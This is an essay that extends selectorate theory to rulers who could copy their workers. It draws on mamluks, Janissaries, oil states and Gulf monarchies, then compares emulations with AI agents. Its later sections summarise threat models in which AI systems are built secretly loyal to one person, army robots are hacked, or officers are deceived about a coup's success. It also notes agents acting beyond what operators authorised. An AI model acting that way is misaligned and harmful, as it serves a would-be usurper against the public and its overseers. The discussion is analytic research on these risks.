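That hope would be hard to sustain once the copying started. If supporters expect a one in five chance each year of losing their places to copies under any ruler, they will value next year's payment at only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its amount. Putting d = 0.72 into the formula with W/S = 0.01 raises the bill from 10.1% to 28% of the budget. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a similar weakness in new autocrats, whose supporters don't yet know who will keep a place. A ruler would probably be in most danger after his supporters discovered the plan and before the copies could replace them. He might reduce that danger by starting with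 clerks too junior to hurt him, or by hiding his plan to replace the generals.

### If copies are property

*The Logic of Political Survival* is about human supporters. The three applications to copies below extrapolate from the book's model, using invented numbers and d = 0.9 throughout.

In the first case, the ruler owns the copies, and testing and resetting keep them obedient, so he does not need to win their support. His coalition consists of the people who could take the copies away from him, because they run the data centres, guard them or hold the saved states. If he once needed 1,000 officers and officials out of a possible 100,000, and now needs only five such controllers, W has fallen by a factor of 200. But how much he must spend to keep their support depends heavily on whether he can replace them and on what they can do to him.

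| Arrangement | Share of the budget the ruler must pay out |
|---|---|
| Any of 500 people could fill the five posts | 10.1% |
| Only these five can, and any three can install a new ruler | 21.7% |
| Only these five can, and any one can bring the ruler down | 100% |
| Only these five can, and all must agree to install a new ruler | 2.4% |

The last row comes from the 2002 model's rule for large coalitions. Since a challenger needs all five controllers, the ruler only has to keep one of them happy. In the third row, he would have to give each of them a fifth of the budget.

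A ruler would want the last arrangement, and might try to get it by dividing a password among the five controllers. But if the computers also needed all five parts for routine orders, any controller could stop the government by withholding his part, which would put the ruler in the third row. The ruler would need a system that let him give orders without the controllers but let nobody replace him without all five. The person who built that system might well know how to bypass it.

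He could instead train several hundred people to do the controllers' jobs. This would bring the bill back to about 10%, but it would also teach more people how to seize the copies. The five controllers would be less willing to train people if the purpose was to reduce their own pay.

The model probably understates the danger from these controllers because its coalition members can only choose between the leader and a challenger. A controller with a million obedient copies might not wait for a challenger, since she could order the copies to put her in charge. A human general who attempts a coup has to persuade other units to follow, as Kapp's backers discovered in 1920.

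### If each template bargains for her copies

In the second case, the copies can refuse to work, and each template's copies act together. A template might set terms before her scan, and her copies would stop work if the ruler broke those terms. The ruler would then be dealing with a few large clans, much as some politicians deal with union leaders or village heads who can deliver many votes. A winning coalition can consist of blocs, as a speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains, so the theory needs little change here beyond measuring W and S in clans.

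If each clan in the government with 50 templates and a million copies does a different essential job, and nobody else has the skills, each clan can stop the government by itself. W and S are then both 50, and the ruler must pay out everything. Adding a second template for each job doubles S to 100 while W stays at 50, so a template who refuses has only an even chance of getting her clan's job back under a new ruler.

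| Trained templates for each job | W/S | Share of the budget the ruler must pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12.2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10.1% |

The first spare template saves far more than all the others combined. Scanning 100 people instead of 50 might therefore be one of the cheapest ways for a ruler to protect himself, as long as the spares are fully trained and willing to replace their rivals. If the two grid engineers agree beforehand that neither will take the other's job, his position is the same as in the first row.

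Skilled people may also have less to fear from a change of ruler than the theory assumes. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that elites in many dictatorships owe their positions to seniority or competence, and can expect to keep them when the leader falls. A clan that runs the only working electricity grid would be in this position, because every challenger would need the clan as much as the current ruler does.

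Running copies fast could also make them more expensive. If a clan's members live at ten times human speed and discount the future by the time they experience, a calendar year feels like ten to them. Their discount factor d for one calendar year falls from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the bill at W/S = 0.01 rises from 10.1% of the budget to 65%. Impatient supporters cost more in the published model too, because they care less about losing future pay. A ruler might therefore keep any clan with bargaining power at ordinary speed. This would be less necessary if the copies cared mainly about their clan's distant future.

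### If copies count as separate supporters

The third possibility is that each copy counts as a person, because the law gives it a vote or because it commands weapons and can decide how to use them. The ruler could then create as many potential supporters as he could afford computers for.

Making copies eligible for key posts would help a ruler who depends on a small elite. If he needs 50 supporters and only 100 nobles qualify, he must pay out 18.2% of his budget. If he makes 900 copies eligible for the same posts, W/S falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the payout falls to 10.5%. The Soviet Union similarly widened the pool of people eligible for senior posts. Tsars had chosen their senior officials largely from the nobility, but Stalin could promote a peasant's son such as Nikita Khrushchev. All of Stalin's officials knew how easily he could replace them.

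Under majority voting, copies could give a ruler control of an election. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters, 2 million of whom support him. If he adds 9 million copies of loyal voters, he has 11 million votes out of 19 million and no longer needs the other 8 million people. W/S is still about one half, so the theory would predict plenty of public goods, as in a democracy. But copies don't need vaccines or clean water. The public goods they would want most are cheap electricity and reliable computers, and the ruler could provide those while letting hospitals close.

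The prediction fails because the theory assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) make this objection about human governments in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, arguing that the composition of a ruling coalition matters at least as much as its size. (This is the political scientist Jonathan Hanson, not Robin Hanson.)

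Copies might also lack the fear that makes supporters loyal. A human general worries that a new ruler will replace her. But Carl Shulman imagined emulations who accept deletion because another copy will carry on their aims. Such a copy might not mind being replaced by a member of her own clan. If the whole selectorate belonged to one such clan, the threat of exclusion would not keep them loyal. The ruler would be as badly off as if W/S were 1, unless the copies supported him for some other reason. So a ruler who wants to control copies through rewards should choose rather selfish ones. Selfless copies would be safer only if they already shared his aims, and they could all abandon him at once if they stopped sharing them.

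### Revenue that does not depend on residents

In the theory's original version, people outside the selectorate can hurt a ruler only by, as Gallagher and Hanson describe it, choosing leisure over work. If he taxes them too heavily, they produce less and he collects less. A copied workforce would weaken even this protection.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add to the theory revenue that needs little work from residents, such as oil income and foreign aid. The leader's spare money is this free revenue plus taxes on residents' work, minus what he spends on public and private goods. Public goods recover some of their cost by making people more productive. Suppose schools and clinics cost $200 million a year but raise taxable output enough to bring in an extra $300 million in taxes. A ruler who cares only about money will pay for them. If copies and robots take over nine-tenths of the residents'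 work, the same spending may bring in only $30 million, a loss of $170 million a year. He would still provide whatever the copies needed, such as a power grid.

Treating the output of copies as free revenue extends the theory, and copies would be free only in a limited sense, since somebody has to supply chips and electricity. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) makes the closely related argument that AI and robots could end the mutual dependence of capital and labour. Elites would then want to undo reforms such as public education and would have no incentive to support a basic income for people displaced by machines. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, not the most likely outcome.

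The residents could still revolt. In simplified form, people in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model rebel if

(chance of success) × (gain if the revolt succeeds) > cost of taking part.

If someone would gain 100 from a successful revolt and lose 10 by taking part, she rebels when the chance of success is above 10%. If that chance is 20%, the ruler can keep her from rebelling by improving her life until the gain falls below 50, or by banning meetings and closing newspapers until the chance of success falls below 10%.

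Repression reduces the revenue of a ruler who depends on taxes, because people who can't travel or share information are less productive. A ruler with oil loses less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that governments with large unearned revenues responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while governments without such revenues provided more public goods and democratised. By analogy, a ruler supported by copies would choose repression.

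Gallagher and Hanson think the model makes this choice too stark because it treats schools and a free press as parts of one quantity, so a ruler cannot provide more of one and less of the other. China and Vietnam have provided schools while restricting the press for decades. Gallagher and Hanson prefer the approach of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the danger of revolution can push rulers towards policies that excluded people want. If this is right, residents might get something from a ruler even after their work had lost its value to him. A very productive copied economy could make it cheap to feed and house everyone. Copied watchers and armed robots would make repression cheaper too, and nobody knows which cost would fall faster.

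A revolt can also succeed by giving the ruler's supporters a chance to leave him. *Autocrats, Winning Coalitions, and Mass Revolts* (Apolte, 2016) models coalition members caught in a "loyalty trap" that a public revolt may let them escape. In a country where the ruler owned the copies, a crowd would have to influence the few people who controlled the hardware. Those people might live on a guarded site and never meet anyone from the crowd, but one of them might be able to turn off the power alone.

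### What the evidence supports

Early tests seemed to support the theory strongly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measured W on a five-point scale, built from existing ratings of how governments choose leaders and how openly people compete for power. They reported that countries with larger coalitions tended to have higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties, better public health and less corruption. They also noted that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average.

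Most countries with large coalitions are democracies, though, so some other feature of democracy might explain these differences. The 2003 book tried to separate the effects of coalition size and democracy through residualisation, which meant controlling only for the part of a country's democracy score that W and S could not predict. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes everything W and the democracy score have in common to W, and gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

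When Clarke and Stone put the actual democracy scores back, 28 of the book's 70 estimated effects of coalition size were no longer statistically significant, and another five were significant but had changed sign. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70 effects. For example, the book claimed that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than those in countries with the smallest, and Clarke and Stone found this estimate more than four times too large. The effect on government spending changed sign, with a move from the smallest coalition to the largest raising spending by 2.3% of GDP in the original estimate and lowering it by 4.5% in the corrected one.

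Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualisation but maintained that coalition size predicts public and private goods, and they presented new tests that control for other elements of democracy. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the measures of W and S were so crude. Others also reviewed the evidence, including Ryan Kennedy in a 2009 article on leaders' survival and accountability. In 2022 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published a new indicator of coalition size, based on V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings, and tested it against standard measures of democracy.

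Better data may settle whether W matters separately from democracy, but they may not help much in predicting what happens when supporters can be copied. Clarke and Stone found a correlation of 0.99 between the book's measures of W and W/S, so the two were statistically almost the same variable. Copying could move them in opposite directions. A ruler who needed 1,000 supporters out of 100,000 might come to need five out of five, which lowers W by a factor of 200 and raises W/S a hundredfold. The formula predicts what would happen to his budget, but the data from those countries could not test that prediction.

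The theory also has trouble explaining some governments that already have small coalitions. Gallagher and Hanson argue that it implies all communist countries should resemble North Korea, with a narrow elite and little improvement in most people's lives. But China and Vietnam grew quickly and greatly reduced poverty, as South Korea and Taiwan had under earlier authoritarian governments. Their later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), questions whether S and W mean much in countries without formal rules for succession, and concludes that the theory is "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule".

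Gallagher and Hanson also cite research by Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, who found both the best and the worst economic performance among authoritarian states. A small coalition may therefore make a country's outcomes less predictable as well as worse on average, because they depend heavily on what a few people want. If a ruler needed only five controllers, residents might do well under five who cared about them, but would have little protection if one died and the ruler chose a replacement who didn't care.

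## Earlier rulers who did without their own people's labour or arms

Rulers have long found substitutes for their own subjects. Medieval sultans bought soldiers abroad, some oil-exporting states rely largely on export revenue instead of taxes, and the Gulf monarchies import most of their workers. These cases show what happened to subjects whose ruler needed them less and whether the substitutes stayed obedient, though they can't show how copies would behave.

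### Slave soldiers in Egypt

From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers relied on mamluks, soldiers brought in as slaves. In Egypt under al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan in 1240, most were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Dealers sold them to the sultan as boys. His instructors converted them to Islam and trained them for years in barracks. The sultan then freed them and gave them horses and weapons. A mamluk had no relatives in Egypt and owed his career to the man who had bought him. His sons could not normally join the same regiments, so sultans had to keep buying foreigners.

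Egyptian landowners therefore had few soldiers to offer a sultan or withhold from him. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, contrast them with the lords of Western Europe, who supplied a king's soldiers and could demand concessions in return. In the eighth century, rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic world ruled for about equally long, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney argue that lords who could constrain a king also made his rule more stable. They suggest that reliance on mamluks may explain why Egypt had no equivalent of the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which the English Parliament replaced a king and limited his successors.

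The two regions differed in more than their armies, so kings may have lasted longer for other reasons. In 2014, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 European monarchs and found that monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son automatically succeeded. A clear heir gives courtiers less reason to back a rival, regardless of who supplies the army.

Al-Salih's own regiment, the Bahriyya, shows the danger more directly. He died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was in Egypt, and his mamluks helped defeat it. His son Turanshah then arrived with his own followers and began giving them the best posts. The Bahriyya killed him on 2 May 1250. Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, took the throne, and within months it passed to a mamluk officer, Aybak. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, with more than forty sultans whose reigns averaged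 about six years.

The Bahriyya had been loyal to al-Salih, but not to his family. Copies chosen for their devotion to one ruler might likewise not be loyal to his heir. Unlike al-Salih, their operators could test for this beforehand.

The mamluks did not remain outsiders either. At first, officers held land only as a temporary grant in return for service, and the sultan could take it back. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) shows that land shifted away from such grants over time. Sultans had chosen the officers because they had no families in Egypt, but they started families there, and many put land into religious endowments to provide for their children.

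### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans took boys from their own Christian subjects instead of buying them abroad. *Irritable Istanbulites* (Ürkmez, 2024) describes officials visiting Christian settlements and choosing healthy boys and young men aged 8 to 20. The boys converted to Islam, worked for Turkish farmers while they learned the language, then spent years carrying stone and loading ships before joining the Janissaries, the sultan's infantry. A few of the cleverest went to a palace school and became administrators. Some kept ties to their families. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who rose through this system to become grand vizier, had a relative appointed head of the Serbian Church.

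The early Janissaries could not marry or practise a trade. During the sixteenth century the government relaxed these rules, and Janissaries began to enrol their sons and open shops. The corps grew from under 15,000 men in 1574 to over 35,000 in 1609. Its members now had businesses and salaries to defend, and they were armed and in the capital. Ürkmez counts 28 large uprisings in Istanbul between the end of the sixteenth century and 1826, six of which deposed a sultan. Other troops took part in some of these uprisings, and Janissaries occasionally helped suppress one.

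The Janissaries could also stop a sultan from replacing them. In 1622 they rose against Osman II, who was rumoured to be planning a new army, and he was murdered. Selim III did create a new army, the New Order, which competed with the Janissaries for money. According to EBSCO, Janissaries and their allies in the city attacked the new troops in 1807, and Selim was deposed and later killed. Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, prepared for almost two decades before moving against the Janissaries. He won over the artillery and the religious leaders, and in June 1826 his gunners shelled the Janissaries' barracks. This left the empire without a proper army, and two years later it was fighting a war with Russia that it would lose.

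Some recent historians, Ürkmez reports, see the Janissaries as a voice of Istanbul's population against the sultans' attempts at absolute rule, rather than simply as soldiers who betrayed their master. Once they had shops and neighbours, their interests overlapped with those of the people they had been recruited to control.

Resetting copies would probably keep them from putting down roots in society, since a copy replaced every ten hours can't open a shop or raise a son. But the Bahriyya seized power because a new ruler threatened their positions. They did so within about ten years of al-Salih forming the regiment, before they had much time to put down roots, so isolation from society would not have prevented the coup. Copies might care less about their careers, since Shulman's ideal copy accepts deletion, but the people operating them would still have careers to lose.

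Copies might be easier for a ruler to replace than the Janissaries were for Selim, who had to train his new army in full view of the old one. If a ruler controlled the computers himself, he could prepare a new set of copies in secret and stop the old set the moment the new one started. If someone else controlled the computers, he would have to persuade that person first.

Foreign soldiers have also sometimes been loyal to the end. In August 1792, about 600 of the French king's Swiss Guards died when a Paris crowd and rebel troops stormed his palace. They couldn't save the monarchy because they were too few and most French soldiers no longer supported the king. With a copied workforce, a ruler could have many thousands of guards as loyal as these.

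### Mass armies and the vote

From the late eighteenth century, European governments needed far more of their own people as soldiers. If subjects gain power when their rulers depend on them, they should have gained rights as armies grew.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on the origins of democracy and gives a reason why soldiers might have gained the vote in particular. A government can promise its soldiers land or pensions after a war, but it can break the promise once it no longer needs them. Soldiers who can vote have a way to enforce it. He cites research by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni on this mechanism and notes that most European laws on universal suffrage passed around major wars. War also required higher taxes, and taxpayers could ask for votes in return.

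Britain in 1918 fits the argument fairly well. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men as young as 19 who had served in the war, and to women over 30 who met a property test. The age and property limits for women excluded many of the young women who had made shells. A 2010 study by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than others did. So governments that needed many soldiers made concessions in money as well as votes.

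But Britain had already extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it had a small volunteer army. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and still gave richer taxpayers more weight in its state elections until 1918. Russia made all men liable for service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a lost war and a revolution. In the twentieth century, several dictatorships raised huge armies but gave their soldiers no real choice at elections.

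Fear of revolution is the main rival explanation. Von Knebel quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, as aiming "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But von Knebel doubts that this fear was the driving force, largely because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, because a government can fear a general strike without fearing its citizens' guns. The strikers who defeated Kapp in 1920 were mostly unarmed.

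People have also kept their rights after their governments stopped needing them as soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, France stopped calling men up in 2001 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and none of them took the vote from the men they no longer drafted. This is encouraging for people whom copies might displace, though all three governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

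### Governments that live on oil

A government needs much less cooperation from its subjects to collect oil income than to collect taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives largely on rents, such as oil income far above the cost of production. Foreigners pay these rents directly to the state, and only a few people work to generate them.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil income makes governments less democratic, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He examined three mechanisms. The first, which he calls the rentier effect, is that low taxes leave people less inclined to demand a say in government, and spending on patronage keeps them content. The second is that oil income pays for police and soldiers. The third is that a country can grow rich on oil without the social changes, such as better education and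 more specialised work, that usually accompany growth and may encourage democracy.

He found at least limited support for all three. Oil exports were associated with authoritarian government even outside the Middle East, and so were exports of other minerals, but farm exports were not. This supports the argument about dependence, since farming needs many workers and its profits usually go to private producers.

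Not everyone accepts that taxation has this effect. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected more broadly in 2011 that comparing oil-rich Saudi Arabia with oil-poor Denmark does not show what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil, because the two countries differ in many other ways. So they followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such long-run effect and, if anything, a slight shift towards democracy.

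Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that analysing the long period as a whole obscured a change within it. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, so far more of the money reached rulers. Using mostly similar methods, Andersen and Ross found a negative link between oil and democracy after about 1980. Other researchers have since reported that this result is not robust either.

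The evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is stronger, and Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers it robust. But a country's earlier institutions seem to matter a great deal. In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of its GDP, slightly more than the 12% that Ross gives for Iran in 1983, but Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil. Extra oil income may matter less once a country has an oil industry. Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, finds that in such countries even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political system.

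Oil studies may understate what copies could do for a ruler. Oil brings in money, but the ruler has to spend it on soldiers and clerks who can still refuse to work, while copies would do some of that work themselves. Oil production also depends on workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to a fraction of that, which helped bring down the Shah within months. Those workers were a tiny part of Iran's labour force, and a ruler with a copied workforce might likewise depend on a small group of technicians in his data centres.

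### Foreign workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies use oil money to replace their citizens' labour as well as their taxes. In official figures from the early 2020s, foreigners were about 95% of workers in Qatar, over 90% in the United Arab Emirates, roughly four-fifths in Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, and about three-quarters in Saudi Arabia.

Foreign workers build the towers, staff the hospitals and clean the houses, but they have almost no political leverage, and very few become citizens. Under the sponsorship system, called kafala, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on an employer. Several countries that use it have loosened the rules, but a worker who organises a strike still risks deportation, and employers can recruit a replacement from India, Nepal or Kenya.

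Gulf rulers reward their citizens despite having little need for their labour. Citizens usually pay no income tax and get free health care and schooling, cheap electricity and help with housing. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the government. Benefits rose sharply in 2011, when uprisings spread through the Arab world. Saudi Arabia announced spending of about $130 billion, and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (around $3,500) and a year of free basic food.

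The small number of citizens is part of the explanation. An oil income of $100 billion a year would come to $250,000 each for 400,000 citizens, roughly the number in Qatar. It would come to about $5,300 each for some 19 million Saudis, and $2,000 each in a country of 50 million. Saudi Arabia, with less to share per person, introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it two years later.

The 2011 payments suggest that fear of revolt also matters. In September 2011 Qatar raised basic pay and pensions by 60% for citizens in civilian state jobs and by 120% for military officers. Gulf citizens don't build the roads, but they can protest, and many of them serve in the army and police. They can also back a rival member of the ruling family, which foreign workers can't do.

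Rulers have also needed their citizens' recognition. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the emir fled, and his government had to show the world that Kuwaitis still wanted it back. At a meeting in Saudi Arabia that October, the ruling family agreed with opposition leaders to restore the constitution, and Kuwait elected a parliament in 1992. The citizens' labour had little to do with this concession. But in May 2024 a later emir suspended parliament for up to four years, and the government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

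Bahrain shows what can happen when a ruler distrusts his citizens and has less money to share. Its Sunni royal family rules citizens who are mostly Shia, and it has long recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan and elsewhere into its security forces. When mass protests broke out in 2011, the government offered money, as its neighbours did, but it also called in Saudi and Emirati forces, and its own police and soldiers crushed the protests.

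A ruler with copies might treat residents as Qatar does or as Bahrain did. Residents of a large country would probably need a much bigger copied economy to live as well as Qataris do. They might also lose some of the leverage that Gulf citizens have kept. A Gulf ruler still needs armed people he trusts, and the Emirates introduced conscription for male citizens in 2014 even though it could hire many foreigners. If copies and robots could do that job, citizens would have to rely more on the ruler's goodwill, mass protests or foreign allies.

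### Extending the argument to automation

Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, applies similar reasoning to AI in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). He starts from the idea that people accept democracy when losing an election would hurt them less than imposing a dictatorship would. If machines raise the incomes of owners and lower everyone else's, the rich have more to fear from voters who want to tax them. A government with a "robotized" police force and better surveillance could also exclude people from power more easily. It could arrest a few organisers, which is less likely to provoke a backlash than attacking a whole crowd.

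Boix expects that employers, like rulers, may resist paying for schools and clinics once they need few workers. People without well-paid jobs would then ask for money instead of training.

Boix still thinks a full democratic crisis in rich countries is unlikely, because politicians who ignore displaced workers can lose elections. He counts 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. But rich countries in that period needed large numbers of skilled workers, so we can't infer from them how democracy would fare without that need. And in 2020 V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy, although its income per person was well above Boix's threshold.

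Von Knebel is more pessimistic. He argues that democracy spread partly because it helped states get willing soldiers and educated workers, and that automation could remove both advantages. Rulers might then keep people content with basic services, as in the Gulf, and he thinks such autocracies could be the most stable because they would be popular. But he expects drones to reduce armies' need for people in the near term without eliminating it, and acknowledges that the small number of historical cases makes it hard to generalise.

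The two reviews differ mainly over whether rights can outlast the need that produced them. Norway and the countries that ended conscription suggest that they can, at least while a government still needs its people for something else. Egypt and the Gulf monarchies suggest that people who lack these rights when their ruler finds a substitute will struggle to win them later. So if copied workers ever become possible, it may matter a good deal whether they first appear in a country with working courts and elections.

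### Which substitutes gained power

Subjects often lost bargaining power when rulers needed them less, but only some of the substitutes gained it. Migrant workers in the Gulf, unlike oil wells, can make demands, but they are unarmed and their employers can replace them one at a time. The mamluks and Janissaries gained bargaining power because they were armed, lived together near the ruler and could act as a group before he could bring in anyone else.

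Copied clerks who work on separate files and can't contact one another would be more like the migrants, while copied officers who control drones would be more like the Bahriyya and could probably coordinate better. A ruler could therefore copy his tax office with much less risk than his general staff. But if he copied only the tax office, he would still need human soldiers, and they could demand a larger share of the money it collected.

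## Emulated workforces compared with AI agents

A ruler who wanted workers that could not go on strike would probably use AI agents rather than wait for brain emulation, because agents already exist. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Unlike an emulation, it is not derived from a particular person's brain. Its owner can copy it as easily as an emulation's saved state, so much of the argument about copied workforces also applies to agents. The most detailed published versions of that argument are about agents.

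### Coups with AI workers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from much the same observation as La Boétie, that even dictators rely on other people. AI that could do those people's jobs, partly by controlling robots, would let one person manage without them. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. No system could do this in 2025.

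A head of state could insist that the machines obey him. In one scenario, a country threatened by a rival hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict, so the robots will obey some of his illegal orders.

The head of an AI company might also order obedient systems to build a new generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army would buy some of them. Or a few officials might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to hack into the army's robots.

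Plotters might not even need robots. Forethought imagines an army whose officers all take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Naunihal Singh found that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so this message could work better than seizing a radio station.

Forethought estimates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run between one and ten billion copies. Working around the clock, they would do the work of five to fifty billion people. This estimate is very generous, because if matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion copies would need about a billion H100 chips, or 10,000 times as many as xAI's cluster had in 2024. But a ruler could replace a civil service with a few million copies.

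AI systems would not obey one person by default. Courts, engineers and the public would press for systems that follow the law, and Forethought recommends writing this into model specs, the documents that describe how a company's AI should behave. It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single official can command enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but only in view of other powerful people who benefit from them.

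Armies may also be reluctant to give up command to AI. China's military newspaper has maintained for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) suggests that the military may not be able to hold to this position. Warnings about coups can also backfire. A president who fears that a rival will use AI to seize power might put his own allies in charge of the AI companies and justify this as a precaution.

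### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people to work and think for them, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. This need is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

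The economy is one example of how this influence could disappear. Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and around 60% of national income goes to workers. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so its managers may hand over control to AI even if they don't want to. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less to gain from its citizens' prosperity.

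Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay comfortable, living on investments or government payments, while their share of economic power shrinks. Or machines might outbid them for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities. Human skills could also start to disappear early, because students won't spend ten years learning a job they expect a machine to take. A country that later wanted people to do those jobs again would have few left with the skills.

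A ruler could lose control in this way too. If his AI agents made decisions faster than he could follow, he would approve whatever they proposed. A copied workforce would carry less of this risk, because copies running at ordinary speed would be no harder to follow than human officials. The copies would also keep some human wants, so an economy run by copies of fifty people might neglect everyone else but would at least serve those fifty people's idea of a good life.

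Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh treat technology as the driver of events and society as passive. In both, every feedback makes matters worse and people offer little resistance. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a serious upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

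Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore largely about timing. Workers in a power station have the most leverage before agents can run the control room. If they expect agents to be able to do so in five years, they have good reason to strike now, as Jedlička's argument would suggest. But he shows only that the transition would be less smooth than the scenario implies, not that the strikers would win. A government that survived a strike might then automate faster.

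### What agents could do in late 2026

By October 2026, agents could do much of the work that people do at a computer. They wrote and tested software, searched documents and carried out parts of research projects. AI companies relied on them heavily, and many other firms were trying them out or using them for particular tasks. People still chose most of the problems, checked important results and took over when an agent got stuck. Agents had also acted outside what their operators had authorised, so a ruler could not assume they would obey either.

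Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it notices and corrects 90% of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 90%. A tax office could use such agents fairly soon, since it handles millions of short cases and a person can review the unusual ones. Running a war or a national budget takes thousands of connected decisions, and some mistakes would show up only months later.

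### The two workforces side by side

The entries for copied workforces are forecasts. Those for agents describe systems in use in 2026, except where they refer to future ones.

| | Copied workforce | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likely date | Probably decades away | In use, but not yet able to run a ministry |
| Cost of an hour's work | About $20,000 on the 2025 hardware estimate | Very roughly $2 to $54 |
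| Range of skills | What each template knows or can learn | Very broad, but weak on what nobody has recorded |
| Whose consent | The template's, unless the ruler uses force | No particular worker's, but a supplier may have to agree |
| Predictability of motives | A known person in strange circumstances | A heavily tested product with no life history |
| Capacity to refuse | Depends on the template's convictions | Depends on training, which the owner may be able to change |
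| People needed to build it | Many for each scan, until machines do the laboratory work | Thousands of researchers and chip workers, perhaps far fewer later |
| Pooling what copies learn | No known method | Possible with ordinary training methods |
| Moral and legal standing | A strong moral claim, but no settled law | Disputed, with no legal rights |

### Cost and skills

Leading models cost roughly $10 to $30 per million tokens of output in early 2026. A token is a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 an hour, costing $1.80 to $5.40. Agents also have to read files and reread their own notes, so the true cost might be ten times higher. Even at $54 an hour, a ruler could run about 370 agents for the price of one emulation.

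Emulating a worker takes much more computing than running an AI agent because the program must keep track of every synapse. While the emulated worker checks an invoice, the program also simulates the synapses that help her walk or recognise her mother. An agent needs only the computation that helps it get the invoice right. If it takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match a brain's performance and 10¹⁹ to emulate one, an emulated worker uses as much computing as 10,000 agents.

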